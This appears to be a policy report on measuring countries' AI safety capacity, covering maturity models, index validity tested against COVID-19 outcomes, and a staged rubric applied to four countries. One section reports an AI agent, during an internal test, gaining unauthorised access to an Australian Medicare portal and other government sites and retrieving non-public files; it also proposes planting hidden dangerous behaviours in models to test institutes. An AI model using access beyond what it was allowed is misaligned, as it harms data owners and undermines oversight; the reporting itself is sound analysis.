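Parts of a country's AI safety work are also routine enough for the software model's methods. Incident reporting is the best example. Suppose that an office receives 100 reports of AI incidents a month and normally deals with 10 per cent of them late. The usual limits for ordinary variation are:

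late share ± 3 × √(late share × (1 − late share) ÷ number of reports)

= 0.10 ± 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.01 to 0.19

If 15 per cent of reports are late in a month, the cause is probably chance and the manager can leave the process alone, but 25 per cent deserves an investigation. For a small country that receives only four reports a month, the same formula gives an upper limit of 55 per cent, so at least three of the four would have to be late to exceed it. Several small countries could share an office, or each could review every late report.

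Model testing takes invention when testers decide what to look for in a new system, but it also includes repeated tasks in which improvisation is dangerous, such as granting an agent internet access, watching it during the test and storing confidential material. A written procedure and a colleague's check before each test are ordinary practices at levels 2 and 3, and they might well have prevented the British institute's accident with an unwatched agent in July 2026.

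The software model can also help with grant administration, but not with choosing which projects deserve the money. A funder can set a deadline for decisions, publish how often it meets the deadline and find out why some applications take longer. This would have helped the organisers in poorer countries who left the field while they waited months for a grant.

An outside model can also help officials get attention. In a later note on his essay (Satisfice, 1994), Bach recalls consultants he admired even though they worked with the CMM. Their clients would not take process improvement seriously without the model's authority. A small team in a ministry may need similar backing to get a budget.

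### Copying the form without the function

That stamp of authority also gives companies a reason to fake a maturity level. Some contractors coached their staff before an evaluation and showed the evaluators atypical projects. Bach described a milder problem he called "level envy," in which companies that set out to improve their work ended up pursuing the next level. He had also seen firms keep a simple official process for outsiders while their engineers quietly used a different one.

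Development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews have studied the same behaviour in governments and call it isomorphic mimicry. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection by looking like a venomous one. A government copies the laws, organisation charts and job titles of a successful institution elsewhere, and donors and international bodies treat it as a reformer, even though the new institution may do very little. Officials have no strong reason to make the institution work because its appearance is enough to keep that support, so the failure can last for decades.

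For AI safety, the visible forms are an institute with a familiar name, a seat in an international network, and a law with most of the articles of the AI Act. If a staged framework rewards these, a government knows exactly what to copy. Copying them can also do harm. Pritchett and his colleagues warn against giving a weak organisation heavy tasks before it can handle them. If five new officials have to enforce a copied law on every AI system in the country, they will probably approve whatever companies send them, and the companies can then advertise the approval.

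An institution's form can come before its function without being mimicry. Australia joined the international network before it had an institute, and Germany joined before it had decided to create one. Joining early may have helped officials there argue for an institute, though nobody has shown that it did. An assessor can record an institution without staff as a commitment with a date, and check later whether it has hired anyone.

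An assessor can best tell a working institution from a copy of one by looking at ordinary cases that the institution did not select. The assessor could pick ten incident reports at random and follow each one from arrival to whatever the office did about it. For a testing institute, the assessor could ask for the last three tests and ask whether any developer, minister or partner changed a decision as a result. If confidentiality rules this out, someone from another institute who has security clearance could look instead.

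### What to keep and what to drop

Even one of the people who first drafted the software CMM used it selectively. In an interview with Bach (1997), Judy Bamberger, who later worked as a consultant, said that she ignored the levels and ratings. An assessor of countries could treat the model in much the same way:

| Part of the software CMM | Keep or drop | Use in assessing a country |
|---|---|---|
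| Written practices | Keep | As a checklist for one named body at a time |
| Separate ratings for each area | Keep | For tasks such as testing or incident reporting |
| Plans based on past records | Keep | For recruitment, test schedules and grant decisions |
| Peer review | Keep | Before risky tests and before publication |
| Analysis of causes | Keep | After every serious failure, with the findings made public where possible |
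| Statistical limits | Keep for frequent tasks | Only where there are enough cases each month |
| One overall level | Drop | Report a profile of the three strands |
| One order for all the strands | Drop | Require an order only where one step depends on another |
| Low variation as a goal | Drop for research | Support different methods and accept failed projects |
| The same top level for everyone | Drop | Set a common minimum and let countries choose roles |
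| Grades that decide who gets money | Drop | Look at a random sample of the work |

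## Do national scores predict how well a country performs?

Three tests help show whether a government that climbs a ranking has also become better at preventing harm. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is whether two assessors working separately would reach the same result. Predictive validity is whether countries with higher scores later do better at what the score is meant to measure. A measure can pass one test and fail the others. For example, two assessors who count a country's AI laws will probably agree on the number, even if nobody enforces those laws.

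### How AI safety assessments do on these tests

No assessment of countries' AI safety capacity has clearly passed any of the three tests. On validity, the *Global Index for AI Safety* counted an Argentine police unit as a safety institution, and neither that index nor the World Internet Conference's assessment measures the organised community.

The nearest thing to a reliability test is the one for ETO's paper labels, where two sets of human labels agreed 75 per cent of the time. Nobody appears to have published a test in which two teams scored the same countries separately. The result of such a test would be easy to misread. Suppose two assessors answer the World Internet Conference's 130 questions about one country, and each answers "No" to 80 per cent of them. Even if they answered at random, they would agree on

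0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68 per cent of the questions. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, a common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The assessors have achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Correcting for chance matters here because assessors record "No" whenever they find nothing, so two careless searches would often agree.

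Nobody seems to have compared any of these scores with later events. There has been little time to do so, since the older of the two assessments dates from February 2025. Pandemic preparedness gives a better idea of what to expect.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, while New Zealand scored 54.0.

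Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, compared countries' index scores with how soon they found a case of COVID-19 and how many deaths they reported. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had found a case. Countries with more air travel from the affected Chinese cities found cases sooner, and adding the index improved the prediction very little. The correlation between scores and reported deaths per million people up to 1 July was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. After the researchers adjusted for the share of people aged 65 and over, they found no significant relationship between scores and deaths.

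The index also correlated at 0.82 with the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment under the World Health Organization, but that evaluation predicted deaths no better. Two measures can therefore agree closely even when neither predicts well.

Reported deaths are a poor basis for comparing countries, though. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, and rich countries have more of them. Rich countries also test more people and record causes of death more fully. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They started from estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, and calculated:

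mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American COVID-19 death rates for each age group

Two invented countries of ten million people show the effect:

| | Country K (young) | Country L (old) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Expected deaths at American rates | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Mortality ratio | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Country L lost twice as many people, but it did better than Country K for a population of its age.

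Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was a weak 0.11. Afterwards it was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. With national income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. But when Ledesma and colleagues used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the relationship disappeared. They point out that those estimates rely more on reported deaths, which may well explain the difference, but the favourable result still depends on one institute's model. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the GHS Index website publicised their finding.

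*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that, 300 days after a country's first case, each additional 10 per cent on the index was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. Correcting for incomplete data changed this to 7 per cent fewer deaths, and adjusting for age as well changed it to 10 per cent fewer. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance.

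The date of the comparison matters too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the scores of major European Union countries and the United Kingdom with their deaths per head. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Testing an AI safety index against the first few incidents could likewise produce a correlation with the wrong sign.

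### Preparedness or general state capacity?

Better data did not settle whether the scores predict performance. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used estimates from the same institute as Ledesma and colleagues, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for age, income, altitude and other conditions, it found no meaningful relationship between the preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries whose people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, but the index's 140 questions barely covered strengths of this kind.

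Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, offer a plausible explanation for the mixed results. Among 59 countries with complete monthly records, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but most of the relationship disappeared when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and emerging ones 47.4, so the score largely reflected which group a country was in. Splitting 59 countries also makes a real relationship harder to detect. Ledesma and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation. The category most closely related to mortality was the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and infrastructure. Its correlation with mortality was −0.59, compared with −0.25 for the ability to detect outbreaks.

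PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that higher index scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries, but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. Several islands kept the virus out by closing their borders.

The index probably separates strong states from weak ones but poorly predicts which of two rich countries will do better. The United States had the highest score, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries had lower mortality ratios. Without evidence to the contrary, a funder choosing between Canada and the Netherlands for AI safety work should assume that an AI safety index has the same limitation.

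### AI readiness and diplomatic influence

General AI rankings have been tested in a similar way once. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues examined whether countries that are more ready for AI also have more effective governments and more influence abroad. They first compared five measures, including Oxford Insights' 2023 index and the number of broadband subscriptions. The five agreed closely. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently they rise and fall together, was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

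The researchers conclude that all five indices reflect a country's underlying AI capacity. But Oxford Insights' index correlated at 0.86 with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index and slightly more strongly, at 0.89, with a United Nations index of electronic government services, which is not about AI. The five indices could equally reflect wealth and competent administration.

Countries with higher readiness also had better digital government, but part of this link is automatic because the measures share some components. A more demanding test compared each country with its own past to see whether its results improved the year after its readiness rose. This removes permanent differences between countries, such as a long tradition of good administration. The main analysis used about 495 yearly observations from about 177 countries between 2019 and 2023. A second analysis followed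 countries for up to three years before and after their first national AI strategy. Both gave small estimates that were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is weak evidence against an effect, because a few years may be too short for one to appear and the main outcome, the electronic government index, is a poor measure of influence over other countries. Still, ministers have no good evidence that raising their country's AI readiness score will soon bring it more influence.

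### When general AI policy raises a specific score

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) tries to measure how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings and therefore deserve moral consideration. Language models scored each jurisdiction in six categories, and reviewers checked and revised the results. The United Kingdom came first with 49 out of 100, and the average was 33.

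Mexico had the highest score for its policy environment, 62 out of 100. Rost attributes this to several bills on AI governance since 2020 and a proposed constitutional amendment that would let Congress regulate AI. Neither is obviously connected to AI sentience. If Mexico had received the average policy score of 38, its total would have fallen from 35.5 to about 30.7, and its rank from 15th to 19th.

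China similarly had one of the highest scores for institutional engagement because it requires AI ethics committees. Rost acknowledges that these committees deal with security, competitiveness and social stability, but says the score reflects activity that China could redirect towards sentience. Almost any active ministry could be redirected towards a new subject, so giving credit for this makes it hard to tell whether a score is specific to sentience or reflects general governance. About two thirds of the United Kingdom's points also come from the three categories that Rost says overlap most with general governance. One of its advantages is more closely related to sentience. A 2022 law recognises animal sentience and created a committee to examine how policy affects animals.

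An AI safety index has the same weakness if it gives credit for any AI law. Its designers could require assessors to quote a passage in the law or mandate about preventing serious harm before giving any points.

Rost is unusually open about reliability, reporting that there were no independent blind raters and that repeated scoring gave quite different results for some places. Scores for the Netherlands ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published score of 32.35 puts it 19th, but its highest would have put it ahead of the United Kingdom. Rost recommends using the five broad tiers and treating ranks within them as only indicative. The Netherlands' scores fell in two tiers, so even its tier is uncertain.

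### How much do the weights matter?

Rost also checked how the weights affected the ranking. Weighting all six categories equally hardly changed the order and moved only one jurisdiction to a different tier. An extreme set of weights moved ten jurisdictions to different tiers, but the order stayed much the same. This stability offers limited reassurance, because jurisdictions that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, so almost any weights would give a similar order.

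AI safety capacity may be different, since a country can have many researchers and no organised community. Two invented countries show how much the weights could then matter:

| | Country M | Country N |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 80 | 40 |
| Organised community | 20 | 50 |
| Government action | 40 | 60 |
| Average with equal weights | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Average with half the weight on research | 55.0 | 47.5 |
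| Geometric mean | 40.0 | 49.3 |

Country M leads if research gets more than about 38 per cent of the weight and the other two strands share the rest equally. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores, penalises Country M for its weak community. Nobody has evidence that research should get 33 per cent of the weight rather than 40, so an honest assessor would report that the order of these two countries is undecided.

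### Gaming and producer interest

A score can also lose its value because governments and its producers care about the result. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking compared countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company, for example by counting the procedures a new firm had to complete. A government could rise in the ranking by speeding up only those procedures. This required no false data, but it made the ranking a worse measure of the conditions companies faced.

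The bank ended the ranking in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for its 2018 and 2020 editions. Its review concluded that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. WilmerHale, a law firm the bank hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior leaders. When the data were changed, the bank was negotiating with its member governments, including China, for more capital. The bank's chief executive at the time disputed the report's account of her role.

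A government could game an AI safety index through isomorphic mimicry, by founding an institute that resembles an effective one but does little. Producers of AI scores have interests too; Rost, for example, discloses that he directs the organisation that developed the Sentience Readiness Index. There is no sign that he manipulated the results, but outsiders can't easily judge a producer's good faith. It would help if producers published every change to a score with the reason for it, and paid people with no stake in the result to rescore a random sample of countries. As another precaution, Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues listed countries alphabetically in their chart to discourage readers from ranking them.

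### Outcomes that could test AI safety capacity

To find out whether an AI safety score predicts anything, researchers need outcomes that a country's capacity could plausibly affect and that happen often enough to compare. Preventing a catastrophe is too rare an outcome to use. Some more practical ones are:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of known incidents that officials found themselves | Incidents that nobody has found are missing |
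| Notification | Days from an incident until the government learns of it | Depends heavily on the company |
| Internal communication | Hours from the first warning until the responsible body hears | Minor incidents may not need a quick response |
| Testing skill | Share of planted faults that an institute's testers find | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Repair | Share of reported flaws that developers fix within 90 days | Testers could report only flaws that are easy to fix |

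Planted faults make it possible to test institutes without waiting for an accident. One institute could train a dangerous hidden behaviour into a model and send that model to several others without telling them what to look for. Medical laboratories already check their work in a similar way, by analysing samples whose contents only the organiser knows.

The researchers should publish the scores and choose the outcomes before collecting the results. They should also check whether the score predicts better than national income alone, since the health index may not have done so. Small samples will be a problem. With 24 countries, the number in the World Internet Conference report, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 in size to be statistically significant at the usual level. Ledesma and colleagues' correlation of −0.39 would have just missed that threshold.

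### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how one of these outcomes works in practice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November:

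| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
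| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The simplest measure is the time until the government learned of the incident, which was 83 days. OpenAI caused most of this delay. It took up to 54 days to find the incident in its own records and at least another 29 to report it, which the company attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. A country with excellent officials could have had the same result. But a government can influence a company's delay by law, and Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI.

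The next nine days are better evidence of the government's own capacity. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. After a weekend, they began checking whether the weakness was real. Some checking was sensible, but the AI Safety Institute could have helped with it if someone had told its staff on the first day.

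The Australian government failed to detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An assessor should therefore record "not detected" rather than a detection time of 83 days, which would credit the government for OpenAI's review.

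Later findings also changed the first official account, so a researcher who stopped collecting evidence in September would have understated the incident. That month the deputy prime minister said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. According to the November account, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

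Gandhi and colleagues' profile of Australia had already found that too few government bodies met core cybersecurity requirements, which fits a breach of an outdated portal, though one match could be a coincidence. Services Australia's own record included a more specific warning. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to a national audit that IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes. Those were privacy breaches and this incident was not, but how the agency handled many earlier incidents is probably a better guide to how quickly it would act on a warning than any national score.

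One incident cannot validate or refute a score, but the same review led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide. Researchers could ask the governments concerned when the first warning arrived, when someone read it and when the body responsible for AI safety heard about it. They would have to allow for which address OpenAI used, because an email to a minister's office will be read and passed on faster than one to a public mailbox.

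## What does a staged assessment of real countries look like?

Nobody seems to have published a framework that places countries in stages according to their work on AI safety. The closest examples tend to either use stages or cover AI safety, but not both.

South Africa has the closest match in form. *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Maturity Assessment Framework for South Africa* (Craffert, 2025) presents the country's first annual AI maturity assessment. According to the website CommBox, the assessment has 68 indicators in eight domains, including education, data infrastructure, and security and privacy, and rates maturity from level 0 to level 5. It covers AI in general, not AI safety specifically. Level 0 means "No evidence", so it could mean either that South Africa lacks something or that the assessors failed to find it.

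Boston Consulting Group's matrix also has readiness tiers. IT-Online's *Africa moves from AI ambition to action* (2026) reports that Nigeria was one of only eight economies to move up a tier since 2024, because of progress in innovation, investment and tools for African languages. Yet Nigeria was not among the five African countries where *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found meaningful activity. A country can evidently reach a higher tier for adopting AI with little organised work on AI safety.

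AI safety organisers have written surveys rather than staged assessments. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian newcomer to the field, maps research, field-building and government preparedness across the region, nearly the same three strands as this report. *Introducing SyDFAIS* uses design methods to map the organisations in the field and where they are. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025), in *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way*, call some countries in their region "more mature" and suggest that others could learn from them. Each would help an assessor find evidence, but the assessor would still have to write the conditions for each stage.

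### A simple rubric

The rubric below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. In each strand, a country is at the stage "none" if someone has confirmed that it meets neither of the two conditions for "emerging", and at "emerging" if it meets at least one. To be "established" it must also meet both conditions for that stage, and to be "self-sustaining" it must meet two more. A country can't reach a higher stage by exceeding the conditions for a lower one, so a country with a hundred researchers who all depend on one donor is established in research but not self-sustaining. Each strand gets its own stage, because a surplus of researchers doesn't make up for a government without testers.

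The assessor marks each condition yes, no or unknown. "Unknown" means the assessor has not confirmed the answer either way, including when nobody has looked it up, and it never counts as a no. If a country meets the conditions for "emerging" and those for the next stage are unknown, its result is "at least emerging".

Having few conditions reduces mistakes. Suppose a country is self-sustaining in research, and an assessor has a 95 per cent chance of finding the evidence for each condition, independently of the others. The chance of placing the country correctly is:

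(1 − 0.05²) × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

That compares with 46 per cent for the stage with 15 conditions in the earlier example. When the assessor misses something, the result here is a lower bound, which is imprecise but not wrong.

The thresholds, such as ten researchers, are round numbers with no research behind them. The condition about a paid organiser is better justified, by evidence from Japan. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* counts about 80 AI safety events there in a year, but volunteers run most of the groups and have to turn down promising opportunities for lack of time. A conference that began in Tokyo moved to Oxford in 2026, according to the post because Tokyo lacked funded organisations to keep it. The post is an appeal for money, which is a reason to stress the strain. Still, a count of events alone would have made Japan look much more secure than it was.

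The table gives every judgement for four countries, using evidence up to November 2026. A question mark means that the judgement is doubtful.

| Strand and stage | Condition | United Kingdom | Singapore | Netherlands | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research: emerging (either) | Someone working in the country has published on AI safety in the past three years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| | Someone is paid to research AI safety there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
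| Research: established (both) | Two organisations employ AI safety researchers | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| | Ten full-time equivalent researchers | Yes | Yes? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Research: self-sustaining (both) | People can train as AI safety researchers there | Yes | Yes? | Unknown | Unknown |
| | No single source pays for more than half of the research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
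| Community: emerging (either) | A group has met in the past two years | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Unknown |
| | A course or fellowship has run in the past two years | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes? |
| Community: established (both) | One full-time paid organiser | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Unknown |
| | Five past participants now work on AI safety in the country | Yes? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Community: self-sustaining (both) | Half of the money comes from within the country | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
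| | An organisation has been active for three years | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Government: emerging (either) | A named public body is responsible for AI safety | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Unknown |
| | The country is a member of the international network of institutes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Government: established (both) | A public body has ten staff for AI safety | Yes | Yes? | Unknown | Unknown |
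| | In the past three years it has tested an advanced model, or applied a binding rule against serious harm from AI | Yes | Yes? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Government: self-sustaining (both) | A law sets out the body's task | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| | Its funding has survived a change of ruling party | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |

These answers produce the following profiles:

| | Research | Organised community | Government action | Unknown answers |
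|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | At least established | At least established (doubtful) | Established | 2 of 18 |
| Singapore | At least established (doubtful) | At least emerging | Established (doubtful) | 6 of 18 |
| Netherlands | At least emerging | At least emerging (doubtful) | At least emerging (doubtful) | 12 of 18 |
| Kenya | At least emerging (doubtful) | At least emerging (doubtful) | At least emerging | 15 of 18 |

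The Netherlands and Kenya have almost the same profile, but that doesn't mean they have equal capacity, because a stage marked "at least" is only a minimum. These minimum stages put the United Kingdom, Singapore and the Netherlands in the same order as the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which did not include Kenya.

### United Kingdom

The research result is hard to dispute, since the AI Security Institute alone has several times the ten researchers the rubric requires. Another employer, GovAI, spent part of 2025 working out how independent reviewers could check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments.

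British research does not get a firm rating of "self-sustaining" because there is too little information about who pays for it. The institute has about US$80 million a year. If companies, foundations and universities together spend less than that on AI safety research in Britain, one government budget could account for more than half of the total, and one spending review could end most of the work. Spending figures from Google DeepMind and the main foundations would probably be enough to settle the rating.

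The community needs five past participants who now work on AI safety in the country. GovAI gave permanent posts to three of its former research scholars, who count if they work in Britain. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* calls London the only significant hub in Europe, so two more very likely exist. A British course could remove the doubt by publishing a list of its graduates' employers.

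Britain meets every condition for government action except one. A Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. But no law defines the institute's purpose, so the next minister could change that purpose or close the institute. Founders Pledge, which directs money from donors, takes this risk seriously. It lists $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy think tank, to defend the country's position on AI safety through opinion polls and press coverage. Founders Pledge may overstate the danger because it asks donors for money, but ministers have already changed the institute's remit once.

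The profile therefore suggests a short law that states the institute's task and protects its right to publish. Parliament could also force companies to submit their models, but that is a separate and riskier decision, because developers who now share models voluntarily might then share only what the law requires.

A "yes" for testing in the rubric doesn't mean that a country tests well. Britain gets a "yes" despite its accident with an unwatched agent in July 2026, and a country that had run three careful tests would score no better.

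### Singapore

Singapore's institute belongs to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* treats as the country's equivalent of the British and American bodies. Its S$50 million set-up grant would pay for far more than ten people, and it had tested a frontier model by 2024. However, the centre has a wider scope than most institutes and must balance safety against promoting innovation and the use of AI, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. Singapore's government action would drop to "emerging" if a staff list showed fewer than ten people working on safety, or if three years had passed since the last test of an advanced model.

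Singapore's binding rules would not be enough to improve its assessment. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, it has a new binding law on services that host harmful AI-generated images, but the law covers only one kind of content and would count only under a generous definition of serious harm. Otherwise, Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), advice from a Dutch institute for international relations, describes a country that emphasises standards and guidelines and concentrates on a few niches where it can keep an advantage.

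Research looks strong for such a small country, judging by the paper counts. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which was on the institute's website in July 2026, covers topics that include assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure facilities for testing. The government has kept returning to the subject, and Teo said in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that a second scientific meeting in Singapore would update the priorities. She expected the meeting to discuss systems of several interacting agents. The doubtful answers in this strand are about numbers of people, and the universities could supply those figures.

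An engineer in Tokyo who works on contracts for Japan's institute thinks Singapore has succeeded because it chose a speciality early. The engineer's post, *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, argues that a small country without much computing power can still excel at verifying models that others have built, and that money achieves little until a country has chosen a speciality. Its best example is FAR.AI, an American AI safety research organisation, which announced an office in Singapore at the end of July 2026, weeks after the new priorities came out. The engineer admits that the priorities may not have caused FAR.AI to open the office. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, mentions relationships built over time with two government agencies and the National University of Singapore, so the decision was probably well advanced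 before July. Those relationships are also consistent with a patient strategy. The rubric has no condition for strategy, because any government can write one, but a funder should ask about it.

The community is harder to assign to a stage. The Singapore AI Safety Hub has grown from a local group into one that recruits specialists in agents and model testing, according to the same post. It also incubated Neo Research, which published an independent audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. That is more than many "established" communities could show, and it very likely involves paid staff. But nobody has confirmed that five past participants work on AI safety in Singapore. The obvious next step is for the hub to publish how many people have taken part in its programmes and where they were working 18 months later. If most have left, more courses won't help much, because in the Tokyo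 engineer's view no middle power in Asia can match American or Chinese salaries.

One of the rubric's gates requires a public body to have kept its funding through a change of ruling party. This makes no sense in Singapore, where the People's Action Party has governed since 1959. Singapore would get a confirmed "no" and be held at "established" however secure its institute was. For countries like this, an assessor could instead ask whether the government renewed the money after the first grant ran out.

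### Netherlands

Twelve of the eighteen Dutch answers are unknown, but an assessor could probably settle most of them with a week of phone calls. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have published for years on keeping AI systems under meaningful human control, so the country clearly passes the first stage in research. It is probably established too, since that requires only ten full-time researchers across all Dutch universities, in at least two organisations.

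The best evidence about the Dutch community is that ENAIS, the European network, helped a Dutch organisation recruit its first director. If the director is still there and works full-time, the Netherlands has its paid organiser. If the organisation has closed, an assessor would need new evidence even to rate the community "emerging". *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a directory, lists other groups the assessor could call and gives an activity level for each, which would also need checking.

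The rating for government action depends on how much of the European Union's work counts as Dutch. According to the member list in Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, the Netherlands has no seat of its own in the institute network and takes part only through the EU. The AI Act binds companies there, but the AI Office in Brussels enforces its rules for the most advanced models. The Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023, but the table has a question mark because much of that work concerns discrimination and privacy. A written mandate covering serious harm from advanced AI would remove the question mark, and a record of the authority applying such a rule to a company would meet one of the two conditions for "established".

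The next step is to decide which part of the Dutch state is responsible for advanced AI and what it should do that the EU does not. Clingendael advises the Netherlands to start from its own interests and niches rather than copy other countries' strategies. That seems right, because a small general-purpose institute in The Hague would mostly duplicate the work of the EU's AI Office. A team that specialised in one type of risk could offer the AI Office a second opinion.

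The rubric would misleadingly show the Netherlands losing capacity if Dutch engineers moved to Brussels to work at the AI Office, which the country shares with 26 other countries. Each move would reduce the Dutch count of researchers, although the engineer's tests would protect users in Amsterdam as much as before.

### Kenya

Kenya's membership in the network is the most certain fact in its profile. CSIS reports that it became the last of the ten founding members in September 2024. Membership alone is enough for "emerging" under this rubric, but it doesn't show whether anyone in Nairobi has a budget or a test to run. The government published a national AI strategy in 2025, and an assessor should check whether it assigns and funds AI safety work. Kenya would remain "emerging" if the official who attends network meetings covers AI safety alongside several other duties. It would be "established"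 if it had ten staff and one completed test.

Research and community depend on a few organisations. The ILINA Program in Nairobi combines research with training, so it supports a doubtful "yes" in both strands. The African Centre for Technology Studies, also in Nairobi, was one of the civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This suggests that someone there can judge technical evidence about advanced AI, though one expert may have done the review in a few days. A list of ILINA's current staff, recent papers and former fellows could resolve five or six of the fifteen unknowns.

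The profile suggests a small state unit of about five people. Its first project could be to test how models behave in Swahili, which few of the other members are equipped to do. The unit would not need a confidential agreement with a developer, because open-weight models are available to anyone, as Neo Research's audit in Singapore shows. The software need not cost much, since Inspect, the British institute's testing framework, is open source. Salaries would be the main expense. If a foreign donor paid them, the unit would need a promise of several years to avoid what happened to groups in poorer countries after 2022.

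Comparing Kenya with the Netherlands on government action alone would be a mistake, because the firmness of each rating depends on how easily the evidence can be checked. Kenya's "at least emerging" has no question mark because anyone can look up the network's list of members. The Dutch rating has one, even though the Netherlands has a working supervisory authority backed by binding European law, because the scope of a regulator's mandate is harder to verify than a seat in a network.
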